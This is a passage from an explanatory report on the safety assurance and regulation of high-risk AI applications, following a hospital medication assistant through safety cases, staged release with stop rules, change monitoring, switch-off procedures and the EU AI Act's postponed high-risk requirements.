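Zhou acknowledges that these tests leave gaps. People keep inventing new attacks, a bias test can miss groups nobody thought to compare, and methods for detecting hallucinations may fail when the source documents are incomplete or ambiguous. The framework sets no thresholds, and nobody has yet measured across several organisations whether it reduces defects or incidents. Zhou recommends that people verify the output when the consequences are serious. Because reviewers miss so many errors, a hospital should test this human review as carefully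 as it tests the software.

### Arguing that an application is safe enough

In a safety case, an organisation argues step by step that its system is safe enough for one particular use and setting, and gives evidence for each step. The argument explains why good test results justify releasing a product, which the results alone don't do. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of cars, aircraft and medical products have since adopted them.

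A safety case for the medication assistant could start from the claim that it causes no more than one overdose of a blood thinner in 10,000 drafts at this hospital. The argument would be that three separate measures stop most overdoses and that each was tested on errors the earlier ones missed, with the test results as evidence. The case would also include assumptions, such as that kidney results reach the record within a day. A critic can then challenge a specific step. If the laboratory takes three days, the argument fails even if the test results for all three measures are accurate.

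*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises how the developers of the most advanced AI models, and the researchers advising them, have adapted safety cases. Safety engineers start a safety case early in development and update it until the product is retired. The AI versions mostly concern whether to release a finished model, and argue that it is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. The paper also finds that some AI safety cases place evidence directly under a claim without an argument connecting the two.

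The statistics support this criticism, because passing a few thousand tests at the end of development can't rule out a rare failure. But some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are worthwhile. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because writing a case for safety encourages poor reasoning. Safety engineers similarly worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision the organisation has already made. The paper replies that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, so it should expose problems while there is still time to fix them. That would be an advantage, but the paper doesn't measure whether projects with safety cases have fewer accidents.

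Its criticism is aimed at model developers, but it also matters to a hospital that buys a model. A developer can't know how quickly the hospital's laboratory reports results or whether its pharmacists have time to check doses. The hospital therefore needs its own safety argument for the whole application, which includes the developer's evidence.

### Release in stages

Zhou recommends beginning high-risk uses with a shadow deployment, in which the application runs on real cases but nobody acts on its output. Experts can compare its drafts with what clinicians did, without risk to patients. But a shadow deployment can't reveal automation bias, because no clinician sees the advice. The next stage is therefore a limited release with close monitoring and preset rules for when to stop.

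Suppose the hospital accepts one overdose in 10,000 drafts and decides to stop the release if two occur in the first 2,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the hospital will stop the release by chance only about 2% of the time. If the true rate is 1 in 500, it will stop the release about 91% of the time. But unnoticed overdoses won't trigger the rule, so staff must look for them, for example by checking every blood thinner prescription during this stage.

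#### When something changes

When the model's provider releases a new version, an application can change even if the hospital hasn't touched its code. Zhou advises repeating a fixed set of tests after a change to the model, the instructions, the search method or a large part of the document collection. The wording of the answers may differ, but the assistant must still include the required facts and refuse the same dangerous requests. A new model might require every test, and a small change to the instructions only the relevant ones. But small changes to instructions caused large changes in the consultation notes described earlier, so a team should be slow to classify a change as minor.

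Monitoring can detect unannounced changes. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest repeating the same questions over time and comparing the shares of different answers. One measure adds up the absolute changes in those shares and halves the total. Suppose that in January the assistant recommends keeping the dose for 60% of a fixed set of patient records, reducing it for 30%, and asking a specialist for 10%. In June the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. The measure is then (0 + 10 + 10)/2, or 10 percentage points. The assistant now recommends asking a specialist more often and reducing the dose less often, but the comparison doesn't show which version is right, so a pharmacist has to read the answers that changed.

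#### Switching off and reporting incidents

Before release, a hospital should decide who may switch the application off, and let that person act without waiting for a committee. Staff need a way to work without the application, and the technical team should be able to restore the previous version. Switching the application off carries its own risk if clinicians have come to depend on it, so they should practise working without it.

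An incident report is most useful when it records the model version, the instructions, the documents the search found, the draft, and what the clinician did with it. The team can then reproduce the failure and add it to the fixed set of tests, so that they notice if a later update brings it back. The team should also use the report to correct the hazard log. If clinicians catch only 20% of the errors that pass the fixed rule, instead of the expected 40%, the risk is higher than the one the risk owner accepted, and the risk owner has to decide again whether to accept it.

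### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires many of these steps for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires a provider to identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them, test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use.

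None of the three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk. These include AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the articles apply from 2 August 2028.

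Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could encourage companies to release products early and then avoid improving them. It also matters whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

Under the amended Article 43, medical software doesn't need two separate approvals. The maker follows the assessment procedure in medical device law, and the assessors check the AI Act's requirements as part of it. The European Commission can also limit some of those requirements where device law already protects people equally well, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, warns that realistic failures of a product's AI can make it high-risk whatever its stated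 purpose, so calling it a convenience tool won't necessarily keep it out of that category. Until the AI Act's requirements apply, a product that counts as a medical device still has to meet device law.

Organisations already have a duty to support their staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty, so they must take measures to develop that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Training is worthwhile, but it didn't eliminate automation bias among the physicians in Pakistan.

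Garcia-Lorite and Merino note that the main US guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly.

### Whether the rules reduce harm or produce paperwork

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and merely gave the EU more time. In the preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), EU lawmakers accepted that compliance had been more burdensome than expected, but blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They also said that the changes should not reduce protection.

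If the lawmakers are right, the burden should ease once the standards arrive, but if Raposo is right, the standards will only describe the excessive demands more precisely. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, while a company without one has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to an updated version of European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

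Critics can point out that official approval has failed to prevent disasters. In 2001 patients in Panama died from radiation overdoses after treatment with software that American regulators had allowed onto the market. Written rules also failed to stop the Crown Prosecution Service from relying on a nonexistent case. Compliance costs can do harm too. If they keep a useful assistant out of a clinic without specialists, errors it would have caught will affect patients, and nobody will record that harm as an incident.

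But voluntary measures have left buyers with little reliable information. Thomson Reuters, for example, has not published its tests of its legal research tool. A duty to state accuracy would at least give buyers a figure to challenge. A requirement that the remaining risk be judged acceptable also means that someone has to make that decision, so it isn't left to whichever clinician signs the draft.

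The paperwork is probably worth the effort only if people write it while it can still change the product. The hazard analysis for the medication assistant led the hospital to add a pharmacist's check and to hold back drafts without a recent kidney result. If the analysis had been written after release to satisfy an inspector, it would not have prevented any overdoses.

There is no direct evidence yet on whether the AI Act's high-risk rules reduce harm, because they haven't taken effect. Regulators could gather some by comparing similar products before and after the rules apply, but they would need to start counting both incidents and uses before December 2027.
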